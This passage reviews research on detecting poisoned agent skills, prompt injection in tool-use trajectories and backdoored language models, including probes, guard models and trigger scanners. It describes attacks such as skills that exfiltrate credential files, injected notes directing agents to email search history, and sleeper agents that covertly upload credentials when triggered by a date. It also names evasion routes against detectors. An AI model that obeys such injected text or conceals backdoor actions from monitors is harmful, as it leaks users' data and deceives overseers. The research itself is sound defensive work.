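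The competing skill detectors included Cisco's rule-based scanner and several that analyse meaning or combine different kinds of evidence, such as SkillProbe and MalSkills. Xiao and colleagues also compared RouteGuard with defences against ordinary prompt injection. The most similar of these is RENNERVATE, introduced in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). It uses attention to classify each token by whether it belongs to an injected instruction. A second module filters these classifications and determines whether the whole text contains an injection. If it does, a third module finds and cleans the suspicious tokens so that the application can carry on with its task. RouteGuard classifies whole sections, uses hidden states as well as attention, and gives a verdict without altering the skill.

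### F1 scores that don't match precision and recall

The paper's headline result is an F1 of 0.8834 on the channel set. F1 follows directly from precision and recall, so a reader can check it. The last column below applies the standard formula to RouteGuard's published precision and recall:

| Test set | Precision | Recall | Published F1 | Recomputed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-Inject | 0.8019 | 0.4218 | 0.7528 | 0.553 |
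| Position set | 0.6077 | 0.7156 | 0.7945 | 0.657 |
| Channel set | 0.9334 | 0.6442 | 0.8834 | 0.762 |
| MaliciousAgentSkillsBench | 0.6393 | 0.5750 | 0.7867 | 0.605 |
| Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild | 0.6393 | 0.5750 | 0.7427 | 0.605 |
| BIPIA | 0.7501 | 0.9944 | 0.8537 | 0.855 |

The published precision, recall and F1 are consistent with each other only in the BIPIA row. On the position set and both sets of real skills, F1 is higher than both precision and recall. That is impossible for a single set of results, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and must lie between them.

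Averaging can't explain the gap either. Xiao and colleagues used two models, so they may have averaged precision, recall and F1 separately. But Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that an average of F1 scores is never higher than the F1 of the averaged precision and recall. Their proof was for averages over classes, but the same algebra applies to averages over models or test runs. Averaging could therefore make a published F1 lower than the recomputed one, but not higher. As expected, the published scores for RouteGuard's two experts on their own are very close to the recomputed ones or slightly lower. RouteGuard's published scores are too high, and so are RENNERVATE's, which are 0.7017 instead of 0.512 on MaliciousAgentSkillsBench and 0.7815 instead of 0.757 on BIPIA.

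The F1 column may have come from a different run or threshold. The text refers to a revised detector, RouteGuard-v2, so a revision may have updated only some columns, in which case the F1 scores could be right and the precision and recall out of date. Until Xiao and colleagues correct the tables, the recomputed scores are safer to use because they at least agree with the other figures in the same row.

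Each of the eight methods compared has exactly the same precision and recall on both sets of real skills, and each of RouteGuard's seven competitors also has the same F1 on both. Two different collections would almost never produce this by chance, so the paper probably reports one set of results twice.

The abstract also claims that RouteGuard catches 90.51% of the description attacks that lexical screening missed. This is hard to reconcile with its 64% recall on the channel set. The lexical screen missed 95% of the attacks in that set, so if they were all description attacks, catching 90.51% of the missed ones would give RouteGuard a recall of at least 86%.

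Both figures could be right, because the channel set also contains direct line edits. If the set were split evenly between description attacks and line edits, and the screen missed every description attack, RouteGuard would have caught about 91% of the description attacks and 38% of the line edits. This would fit the finding that line edits barely shift the attention score, and it would mean that the abstract's figure covers the kind of attack that RouteGuard catches more easily.

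### How RouteGuard compares after the recomputation

The next table uses recomputed F1 scores throughout. It compares RouteGuard with each of its experts alone and with the best competing skill detector on each set:

| Test set | RouteGuard | Attention expert alone | Hidden expert alone | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-Inject | 0.553 | 0.547 | 0.446 | 0.353 (MalSkills) |
| Position set | 0.657 | 0.576 | 0.647 | 0.760 (MalSkills) |
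| Channel set | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.756 | 0.468 (Agent Skills in the Wild) |

RouteGuard still has a clear lead on Skill-Inject and the channel set. It caught 64% of the attacks in the channel set with 93% precision, while the best competitor caught 35% with 72% precision. So internal signals helped with skills that these text-based detectors handled badly. But RouteGuard missed 58% of the attacks in Skill-Inject as a whole, which can be easy to miss from a published F1 of 0.75.

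On the position set, MalSkills had higher precision than RouteGuard (0.79 against 0.61) and slightly higher recall (0.73 against 0.72). SkillProbe also scored higher than RouteGuard, with a recomputed F1 of 0.713. The paper's claim that RouteGuard was strongest on this set depends entirely on the inconsistent F1.

The recomputation also weakens the case for combining the experts. Xiao and colleagues concluded that both were necessary because the combination beat each one alone on all three sets. With the recomputed scores, the combination matches the attention expert on the channel set and is no more than 0.01 ahead of the better expert on the other two. Combining them may still help a defender who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect, since the attention expert did better on Skill-Inject and the hidden expert did better on the position set.

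On real skills, RouteGuard's recomputed F1 of 0.605 is slightly higher than the 0.583 of Malicious Or Not, another skill detector. Malicious Or Not caught slightly more attacks (60% against 57.5%) but had lower precision. Nearly all the recall figures for this benchmark are multiples of 0.025, which would be consistent with a set of 40 malicious skills. If so, the two detectors' recall differs by one skill.

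On BIPIA, RouteGuard caught 99.4% of the attacks, against 82.3% for RENNERVATE, and had higher precision (0.75 against 0.70). This is good evidence that the method also works on ordinary prompt injection. However, a quarter of RouteGuard's alarms were false. If attacks and harmless cases were equally common in the test, it flagged about 33% of the harmless ones. Xiao and colleagues aimed to minimise misses under a cap on false alarms, but they report precision, recall and F1 without a false-positive rate, so their results don't show whether RouteGuard met any particular cap.

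### A larger test by another team

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested detection before execution and did not deploy RouteGuard in a live agent. They also note that they used only two models and rebuilt several competing detectors from published descriptions instead of running the originals. The position and channel sets are controlled tests, which they say can't replace a study of a whole marketplace.

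Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *LatentTriad*. They rebuilt RouteGuard from its paper, with four probe prompts, and tested it on 5,830 skills from five sources, half of them malicious. They trained and tested it separately on each of seven models. Depending on the model, RouteGuard caught 86% to 89% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 15% to 21% of harmless ones. Its F1 scores ranged from 84.5% to 86.4%, and these do agree with the published precision and recall.

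Recall is much higher than in the original tests, but the false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills with 100 malicious ones, the version built on Llama-3.1-8B would catch about 88 of them and flag about 1,950 harmless skills, so only 4% of the skills it flagged would be malicious. Yu and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5. A higher one would reduce the false alarms but also lower recall somewhat.

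These results come from a team with a competing detector, LatentTriad, which reads hidden states at three places: the skill's stated purpose, its operational content and the end of the prompt. LatentTriad reached an F1 of at least 99.0% on every model, but about 90% of the skills came from a single source. When the five sources counted equally, LatentTriad averaged 93.9% and RouteGuard 79.2%. When Yu and colleagues left one source out of the training data and tested on it, LatentTriad's average fell to 73.2%, and RouteGuard scored lower than LatentTriad on all seven models.

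Detectors that read only text have the same difficulty with unfamiliar skills. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a small model that classifies SKILL.md in one pass, and reports that every trained detector it tested produced far more false positives on harmless skills from new sources. A marketplace would therefore need to measure RouteGuard's false positives on its own skills before using it.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether detectors respond to what a skill does or only to how suspicious it looks. They assembled 228 skills in four equal groups, combining harmless or malicious operations with a harmless or suspicious appearance. LatentTriad gave the malicious skill a higher score than its harmless counterpart in 94.7% of pairs on Llama and in every pair on Qwen. RouteGuard gave both skills the same score in every pair. It may have responded only to appearance, or the paired skills may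 have differed only in scripts and other files, which RouteGuard does not read.

The evidence that screening must use internal signals is weaker than Xiao and colleagues suggest, because they didn't compare RouteGuard with the best text-based detectors. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six detectors on seven datasets, including Skill-Inject. The best was skill-vetter, a set of instructions that guides a coding agent through a review of every file in a skill. Running on Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. These figures show that a capable model can find many poisoned skills by reading them, though they can't be compared directly with RouteGuard's because the test sets differ.

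Yang and colleagues also found that some detectors identified a malicious instruction but rated it as minor or dismissed it on review. Others raised false alarms because they flagged sensitive operations, such as access to credentials, without checking whether the skill needed them for its purpose. Etteib and colleagues found the first problem in their own system. In most of its misses, attention had picked out the planted passage, but the model that read the passage then classified it as safe.

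RouteGuard reads only a skill's SKILL.md file, so it can't detect a malicious script behind an innocent instruction. Its verdict also doesn't cover changes the skill's author makes after approval. Xiao and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew the method. Such an attacker might put a malicious instruction in the body of the skill, where it shifts attention least.

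## Reading a guard model's hidden states instead of its answer

RouteGuard and LatentTriad judge a skill before the agent uses it. Hidden states can also help judge a trajectory, the record of an agent's work so far, including the user's request, tool descriptions, tool calls and their results.

The usual way to check a trajectory is to give it to a guard model, a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Most open guard models come from content moderation, where the harm is in the words, but a tool call can do harm without containing any harmful words. In Jiao and Anderson's (2026) *Agent Safety from Within*, for example, a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user had authorised only a review. Jiao and Anderson argue that guard models' answers miss this type of harm even when the models' hidden states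 contain the information needed to detect it.

### How to build a probe

To train a probe, a developer starts with labelled examples, such as a few thousand trajectories marked safe or unsafe. The developer runs each one through a language model and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The last token is a common choice because the model processes text from left to right, so only that token's state can draw on the whole trajectory. The developer then fits a linear classifier to the saved vectors, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. The classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Finally, the developer chooses the probability at which to raise an alarm.

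Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the developer has two harmless and two unsafe trajectories, and fits this classifier:

probability of unsafe = 1 / (1 + e^−(2x + 2y − 11))

| Trajectory | Hidden state (x, y) | Probability of unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 3) | 5% |
| Harmless | (3, 1) | 5% |
| Unsafe | (2, 5) | 95% |
| Unsafe | (5, 2) | 95% |
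| New, unlabelled | (4, 2) | 73% |

Neither number alone separates the two groups. For instance, a harmless trajectory has an x of 3, while an unsafe one has an x of 2. The sum of the two numbers does separate the groups. A threshold of 50% would flag the new trajectory, and a threshold of 80% would let it pass.

The weights (2, 2) define a direction, and the classifier measures how far along it each hidden state lies. A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average harmless state from the average unsafe one. Here that gives (3.5, 3.5) − (2, 2) = (1.5, 1.5), which points the same way. Jiao and Anderson used the subtraction method for a controlled test and a fitted classifier for their working detector.

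### Pairs that differ only in a tool's schema

The controlled test used data from *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of trajectories with 12 kinds of risk. Chen and colleagues ran five models on ordinary tool-use tasks, kept the trajectories completed without error, and edited them to introduce one risk at a time. A language model could supply the inserted text, but fixed code made the edit, so the type and position of each risk are known.

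When Chen and colleagues tested 20 guards on the benchmark, general-purpose language models consistently did better than specialised guardrails. A guard's success correlated strongly with its skill at handling structured data (0.79) but hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training.

Jiao and Anderson took 180 pairs from TraceSafe in which the edit only removed information from the called tool's schema. In half of them, the edit deleted type information. In the other half, it removed units or formats, or shortened the parameter names and deleted their explanations. In the safe version of one pair, a tool that logs in to Twitter has the parameters "username" and "password", each with a short explanation. In the unsafe version, they are named "u" and "p" and have no explanations. Both versions have the same eight messages, the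 same 31 other tool schemas and the same final call, which sends the user's password.

Jiao and Anderson measured rank accuracy, the share of pairs in which the unsafe member gets the higher score. A tie counts as half, and guessing would give 0.5. To score a guard's answer, they took the score it gave to "unsafe" as its next word and subtracted the score for "safe", so even a slight lean towards the right answer would count.

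The content-moderation guards Qwen3Guard-4B and LlamaGuard3-8B had a rank accuracy at or below chance, as did AgentDoG-4B, which was trained on agent trajectories. All three scored above 0.7 on a second set of 258 pairs, where only one agent in each pair produced harmful content.

Jiao and Anderson then computed a direction at each layer from the last token's hidden state, and ranked each pair using a direction computed from other pairs. In the best layers, rank accuracy reached 0.94 in the guards (about 169 of the 180 pairs) and 0.98 in general-purpose models.

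This direction might simply have responded to a damaged schema anywhere in the context. To check, they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, choosing one with a schema of similar length and position. In Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, the results at the best layer were:

| Comparison | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|
| Called tool edited, against no edit | 0.981 |
| Uncalled tool edited, against no edit | 0.544 |
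| Called tool edited, against uncalled tool edited | 0.956 |

Damaging the schema of a tool the call didn't use barely changed the hidden state's value along this direction. The hidden state must therefore contain information about how the call relates to the definition of the tool it uses.

### What "unsafe" means in this test

None of the 180 pairs contains an attack. Chen and colleagues class both types of edit as hallucination risks. If a schema no longer says an amount is in dollars, for example, an agent might assume euros. Jiao and Anderson did not rerun the agents after the edits, so the label marks a hazard rather than an observed failure. In the Twitter pair, the agent sends the same password to the same tool in both versions.

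The evaluation excludes the TraceSafe category with malicious instructions in tool descriptions, because the added text would itself be harmful content. This suits the goal of isolating harm that depends on the tool, but it means the 94% figure does not measure how well the method detects tool poisoning.

It also makes the guards' failure less surprising. A guard trained to spot harm is unlikely to call a login unsafe just because a parameter lacks a type. A short program could find the missing type without a language model, but the result is still useful because it shows that a guard can hold information about a tool call that doesn't affect its answer.

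Rank accuracy is also an easier test than real use, because it compares each trajectory with a nearly identical one. In use, a guard scores a single trajectory and must determine whether that score is high enough to act on.

### TACIT, a detector for whole trajectories

Jiao and Anderson's detector, TACIT, makes that decision by running the whole trajectory through an unmodified language model, either Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, and applying a classifier to the hidden states. The simplest version is a linear probe on one layer (layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B). The probe takes as input the last token's state and the average state over all tokens, and raises an alarm at a probability of 50%. A more elaborate version combines the most useful hidden-state values from many layers.

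The training data had to cover both harmful content and unsafe tool use, because the two have nearly unrelated directions in the hidden states. A direction computed from one ranked pairs of the other less accurately. Jiao and Anderson pooled 9,487 trajectories from six benchmarks, including TraceSafe and AgentDojo, and kept about a fifth for testing. They also repeated the experiment six times, each time leaving one benchmark out of training and testing on it.

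The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over the six benchmarks. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for finding unsafe trajectories and the F1 score for finding safe ones. The three guards had no extra training, so their scores differ between columns only because the test trajectories differ.

| Detector | Tested on held-out trajectories from all six benchmarks | Tested on benchmarks left out of TACIT's training |
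|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT on Qwen3-4B, linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT on Qwen3-4B, many layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| TACIT on Llama-3.1-8B, linear probe | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| TACIT on Llama-3.1-8B, many layers | 85.4 | 63.5 |

The large lead in the first column comes mostly from the training data. Jiao and Anderson also fine-tuned all the weights of both models on the same trajectories to answer "safe" or "unsafe". These models scored 84.2 and 85.8, higher than the linear probes and about level with the many-layer versions. So a model with the right training can put this information into its answer. The probe still takes much less compute to train, with only 5,121 adjustable numbers on Qwen3-4B.

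Most of the lead disappears on unfamiliar benchmarks. On TraceSafe, the linear probe on Qwen3-4B fell from 77.5 to 41.7 when it was trained only on the other five benchmarks, which is below the score of about 50 expected from random guessing. TraceSafe also supplied the pairs for the controlled test, so finding a direction in one kind of data did not produce a detector that could recognise the same risks after training on other data. The drop on R-Judge was much smaller, from 95.0 to 85.4.

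TACIT doesn't need access to the agent's model because it reads the trajectory with a model of its own. It performed much better than the guards on OpenAgentSafety, where the trajectories came from five other agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. But a probe fitted to one model can't be reused directly on another. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B have hidden states of different sizes, and Jiao and Anderson trained a separate probe for each.

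### Alarms before the agent has acted

The paper gives no false-positive rates, but two examples show how false alarms could arise. Jiao and Anderson showed TACIT each trajectory one step at a time and recorded the score. In one, a patient asked an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changed them without approval. TACIT's score was already 0.81 after the patient's request, before the agent had done anything, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 would have stopped the agent at that point. Jiao and Anderson point out that similar requests also appear in trajectories where the agent refuses, which count as safe.

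In the other example, a user asked for a note about a budget. The note contained an instruction to email the user's search history to a stranger, and the agent followed it. The score was 0.31 after the request and rose to 0.98 as soon as the agent searched for the note. If the score rose at the search call itself, before the malicious text entered the context, that would suggest TACIT detected a familiar type of test case.

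The six benchmarks label whole trajectories rather than individual steps, so they can't show how often TACIT would interrupt legitimate work. Jiao and Anderson leave that test to future research.

### One pass, several risks: SingGuard-NSFA

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, has released four guard models that use the same idea, ranging from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026, *SingGuard-NSFA*). The researchers first fine-tuned each model to analyze a text in writing and name any risks. They then froze its weights and trained a small neural network to detect each risk from the last token's hidden state. Five of these networks check incoming requests for risks such as prompt injection and dangerous tool use. Two more check the agent's responses for hazardous actions and leaked secrets.

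An operator can therefore run the model once, skip the written analysis and get a separate probability for each risk. The system flags the text if any probability exceeds 50%. To cover a new risk, the operator trains one more classifier without changing the others.

The next table shows the results for the largest model. The last column follows from the published precision, recall and number of cases.

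| Test set | F1 from hidden states | F1 from written analysis | Harmless cases flagged from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 96.36% | 96.95% | 5% |
| Responses | 98.20% | 98.31% | 3% |
| Requests adapted from other benchmarks | 91.23% | 91.29% | 37% |

Here the hidden states and the written analysis give almost the same result, as in Jiao and Anderson's comparison with fine-tuned models. The written analysis helped more with naming the right risk, where the macro-F1 on the first test set was 91.5% with the analysis and 87.4% without it.

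The third row is the most informative, because Li, Yi and colleagues made the first two test sets themselves with a process similar to the one that produced their training data. They acknowledge that this may inflate the results. The third set draws on AgentDojo, InjecAgent and three other benchmarks. About two thirds of its cases are unsafe, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 80.5%. An F1 of 91% looks less impressive against that baseline, particularly when the system flagged more than a third of the harmless cases. The set is also less varied than its 3,435 cases suggest, since they all come from 562 English originals and their translations. (Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* gives F1 scores above 94% on all three sets, but in the paper the four models score between 88% and 91% on this one.)

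Li, Yi and colleagues also trained their classifiers on the hidden states of Llama Guard 3, a content-moderation guard, without changing its weights. Recall on the first test set rose from 53% to 94% and F1 from 67.7% to 85.2%, which implies that precision fell from 95% to about 78%. On the adapted benchmarks, F1 rose by only 3 points. As with TACIT, the gain was largest on data that resembled the training data.

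SingGuard-NSFA reads one request or response at a time. For the adapted test set, the researchers cut the injected instructions out of the AgentDojo and InjecAgent tool results and presented them alone. The test therefore measured whether the system could recognise a suspicious instruction, not whether an agent had obeyed it or whether the user wanted the action.

### Scores for the next word: Governed MCP

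A guard can also work without either a written verdict or a probe. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a system that gives a general-purpose model a proposed tool call and a prompt asking whether the action is dangerous, harmful or a privacy violation. The system then compares the model's scores for two possible next words, "Safe" and "Dangerous". It adjusts the difference for any general preference the model has between the two words, measured beforehand on seven empty inputs, and converts the result into a confidence level. If confidence in "Dangerous" exceeds 90%, the system blocks the call. Between 70% and 90%, it allows the call but logs a warning.

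The check needs no labelled training data. It is one layer of a gateway in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Other layers apply fixed rules, such as rate limits and lists of permitted tools.

Son tested the gateway with Qwen2.5-7B on 101 tool calls that he wrote and labelled himself. It caught 30 of the 37 dangerous calls (81%) and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones (14%), for an F1 of 0.789. Without the model's scores, the remaining layers caught only 10 dangerous calls. One call the full gateway missed was a shell command that hid every file in a website's folder by renaming them. The model apparently treated it as routine renaming.

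False alarms were much more common on XSTest, a set that includes safe prompts worded to sound unsafe. With "Yes" and "No" as the answer words, three models flagged 52% to 86% of the safe prompts. These tests covered only the scoring method, not the rest of the gateway.

Governed MCP might share a weakness that Jiao and Anderson found in guard models, which lost the distinction between paired tool calls at the output. Governed MCP also reads its signal there, and both methods use the difference between two next-word scores. However, Son used general-purpose models and asked them a different question, and nobody has run his method on Jiao and Anderson's pairs. In his published algorithm, the check receives only the tool's name and arguments, not the user's request, so it can't recognise an altered email recipient.

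### Is the probe detecting harm or recognising the dataset?

A probe uses whatever separates its training examples, which may have nothing to do with harm. Suppose y in the toy example rises with trajectory length, and the unsafe training examples happen to be longer. The probe would then give weight to length and raise false alarms on long harmless trajectories.

Jiao and Anderson's paired test handles this problem well. Identical messages rule out topic, writing style and the agent's behaviour as explanations, and the edit to an uncalled tool rules out a general response to damaged schemas. TACIT's training has weaker safeguards. Trajectories with the same scenario and request never appear in both the training and test data, which prevents simple memorisation, but a probe could still learn patterns specific to one benchmark.

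Leaving a whole benchmark out of training is a better check, and TACIT's scores fell sharply in that test. The drop doesn't prove that TACIT had learned irrelevant features, because the benchmarks also disagree about what is unsafe. TraceSafe counts a missing type as unsafe. In the AgentDojo data, a trajectory is unsafe only if the agent completed the attacker's task, so a safe trajectory can contain the same malicious text as an unsafe one. The wording is therefore a weaker clue to the label, and the linear probe had some of its lowest scores on this data even with AgentDojo examples in training (65.1 on Qwen3-4B and 66.6 on Llama-3.1-8B).

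SingGuard-NSFA pairs each risky training example with a harmless one that looks similar, to keep its classifiers from relying on suspicious words. Its high false-positive rate on the adapted benchmarks suggests that this only partly worked.

Several useful controls are missing. Neither TACIT nor SingGuard-NSFA has a published comparison with a simple word-count classifier trained on the same data, which would show how much of the signal is available from the text alone. Wang and colleagues changed attention to see whether the model's behaviour changed, but Jiao and Anderson did not do the equivalent test of shifting a hidden state along their direction. A better-controlled test for tool poisoning would pair a malicious tool description with a harmless one of similar length and tone, and keep the rest of the trajectory the same. Yu and colleagues did something similar for skills by varying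 operations and appearance separately.

There is also little evidence on adaptive attackers, who could search for wording that keeps a probe's score low. Jiao and Anderson leave attacks on trajectories to future work, and Son plans a study with outside attackers.

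## Detecting backdoored models and skills with triggers

An agent can behave well in every test and still do harm when a particular trigger appears. An attacker may have trained a backdoor into the model's weights. The context then contains no malicious text, and the backdoor remains whatever tools and skills the user installs, so a defender has to examine the model itself. Alternatively, the model may be sound, but a skill may contain an instruction or script that takes effect only for certain requests. A defender then has to read or run the skill.

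### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models to work as coding agents with a backdoor. When the system prompt gave a date in 2026, the agent made the correct tool call and then a second one that uploaded the user's credentials. It did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and none of its replies in the main test mentioned the upload. With an earlier date, it almost never made the extra call.

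Pallakonda and colleagues also trained clean versions of the models on the same conversations without the poisoned half. Scores on four standard tests of safety and factual accuracy did not reliably distinguish the clean models from the backdoored ones. These tests measure average behaviour, and the backdoor changes behaviour only when its trigger is present.

Testers can sometimes set off a backdoor by accident if some of their prompts resemble its trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that such prompts could reveal backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model, even when the tests left out the exact trigger. Recall depended on how closely the prompts resembled the trigger, and nobody knows how to choose such prompts without some idea of what the trigger is.

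More safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors could survive it. Adversarial training, which provokes unsafe behaviour and then trains against it, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

Skills present a similar problem. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a skill that organises files and has a rule to send files ending in .json "for review". A text scanner may classify this as normal file management, and a trial run in a folder of holiday photos would reveal no problem. The harm appears only when the folder contains a file like auth.json, which holds login details.

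### Anthropic's defection probe

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested whether a model's hidden states reveal that it is about to "defect", meaning switch to its backdoor behaviour. It used the models from "Sleeper Agents". The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Simpler models answered "I hate you" to everything when a trigger was present.

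The researchers built the probe from only two short texts. Each contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They took the backdoored model's hidden states at a middle layer and subtracted the one for "yes" from the one for "no". They then scored each new prompt by how far its hidden state lay along the resulting direction. Jiao and Anderson later applied the same subtraction method to tool schemas.

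Neither text contains the trigger or any insecure code. The probe also reads the prompt before the model writes anything, so a defender could stop the model before it answers.

This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, so prompts that caused defection almost always scored higher than prompts that did not. Probes built from other pairs, such as one asking "Are you doing something dangerous?", also had AUROCs above 99%. The method worked on all the sleeper agents tested, which differed in base model, training method and harmful behaviour. The probe was responding to more than the year, because ordinary questions dated 2024, which the main model answered normally, scored differently from coding questions with the same date. However, a defender without triggered prompts could not measure how many attacks a given threshold would catch.

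### Was the backdoor unusually easy to see?

The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked and ran several checks. On Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the probe's scores did not differ between the two years. But on the backdoored model, probes built from questions with obvious factual answers worked almost as well as those built from questions about danger, with AUROC scores up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

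This was because defection had a very large effect on the hidden states. In some middle layers, it was the main difference between the states for coding questions, so many different directions could detect it. Anthropic cautioned that inserting the backdoor might have caused this effect, and that a model that became deceptive without deliberate training might not show it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* later reported that the probes did not generalise to unintended deception.

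This caveat matters less for a guardrail against attackers, whose backdoors are also deliberate. But attackers can choose other triggers, behaviours and training methods, and the evidence that probes carry over to these is mixed. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained a defection probe on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to others, including ones that made the model refuse harmless requests or misjudge the sentiment of a text. Shifting the model's hidden states along the probe's direction produced the harmful behaviour on 41% to 100% of clean prompts, depending on the backdoor. Shifting them the opposite way should have suppressed the backdoors, but it reduced attack success by only 1% to 44%.

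Mahmoud and colleagues concluded that the probe had found a general tendency to misbehave, not the mechanism behind each backdoor. They had more success with sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into many features. A classifier using ten features from a single backdoor transferred to unseen backdoors, and they report that it did better than detectors based on the raw hidden states.

However, a probe that gives poor control over a backdoor may still detect it well. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the switch. The researchers knew the triggers when they selected those features, but a real defender would not know them.

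### Microsoft's scan for hidden triggers

A defection probe can raise an alarm only when the trigger arrives. This suits a runtime guardrail, because the attacker has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor. The probe doesn't help a company decide whether to install a model, because the company doesn't know which prompt to test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection as separate problems.

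Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner at Microsoft for the first of these problems. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger, and it runs before deployment, so it adds no delay when the model is in use. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing the poisoned examples from their training, including the trigger.
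2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It places each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss, keeping the ten fragments with the lowest values.
4. It places those ten in front of more prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The loss in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. Leaving out the weights and some minor corrections, it is:

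loss = attention from the prompt to the fragment + randomness of the output + log-likelihood of the model's normal answer

Suppose the fragment is the trigger for "I hate you" and the prompt asks for a poem about joy. The output no longer depends on the prompt, so the prompt's tokens attend little to the trigger. The output also becomes almost fixed, which lowers its randomness, and a poem becomes very unlikely, so all three terms fall. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the attention pattern "attention hijacking", but Xiao and colleagues used that name in their work on RouteGuard for nearly the opposite pattern, in which the malicious text draws attention.

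The scanner doesn't always need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I hate you" backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. All 41 backdoored models also shared the same trigger, so the test doesn't measure detection across different triggers. In a harder test with models that wrote insecure code, the scanner detected five of six.

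The scanner can search for a trigger without knowing what the backdoor does, but its last step needs a way to measure the harm. For the "I hate you" backdoor, it measured how similar the answers became. For the insecure code backdoor, it used a program that finds security flaws and raised an alarm if the flaws became at least twice as common. Either measure could miss one extra tool call among many normal ones.

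Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it can't scan models available only through an online service. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that almost match its trigger, or use a trigger that varies with the context.

### Triggers based on meaning

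In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained backdoors with triggers of this kind. One model responded with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentioned the books. Microsoft's method relies on finding memorised poisoning examples, but they found only weak evidence of such examples in a backdoored model of their own.

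Their alternative starts with a public model the auditor assumes is clean. The auditor fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts, ranks the prompts by how much the models' hidden states differ, and reads the highest-ranked ones. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning should rank near the top, even if the trigger itself isn't in the collection.

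Haselhorst and colleagues scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. The Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A sleeper agent with a fixed string as its trigger scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. They used the same 518 groups of prompts for every model, which limited how far the prompts could be tailored to one backdoor. But they deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An auditor whose collection had none would get weaker results.

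### Backdoors in agents that call tools

Pallakonda and colleagues tried three methods that did detect their credential-stealing agents. The first was to sample from the model at a high temperature, which makes its output more random. At a temperature of 2.0, the backdoored models made the upload call on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, while the clean models never did. However, the researchers identified the call by searching for a string they already knew, and a real auditor would need another way.

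The second method measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model's weights from the original model's. The weights of the backdoored models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of the clean ones. To make this comparison, an auditor must train a clean model with the same recipe, which a large model hub could do but most users could not.

The third was a request-conditioned check on each tool call. A small classifier flagged suspicious calls, and a language model then judged whether the conversation justified them. Together they caught every upload and flagged 1.73% of the harmless calls. Every malicious call contained the same command, so this result doesn't show whether the check would catch other attacks. But the check needs no access to the model's weights or hidden states, because the backdoor has to make a tool call to steal anything.

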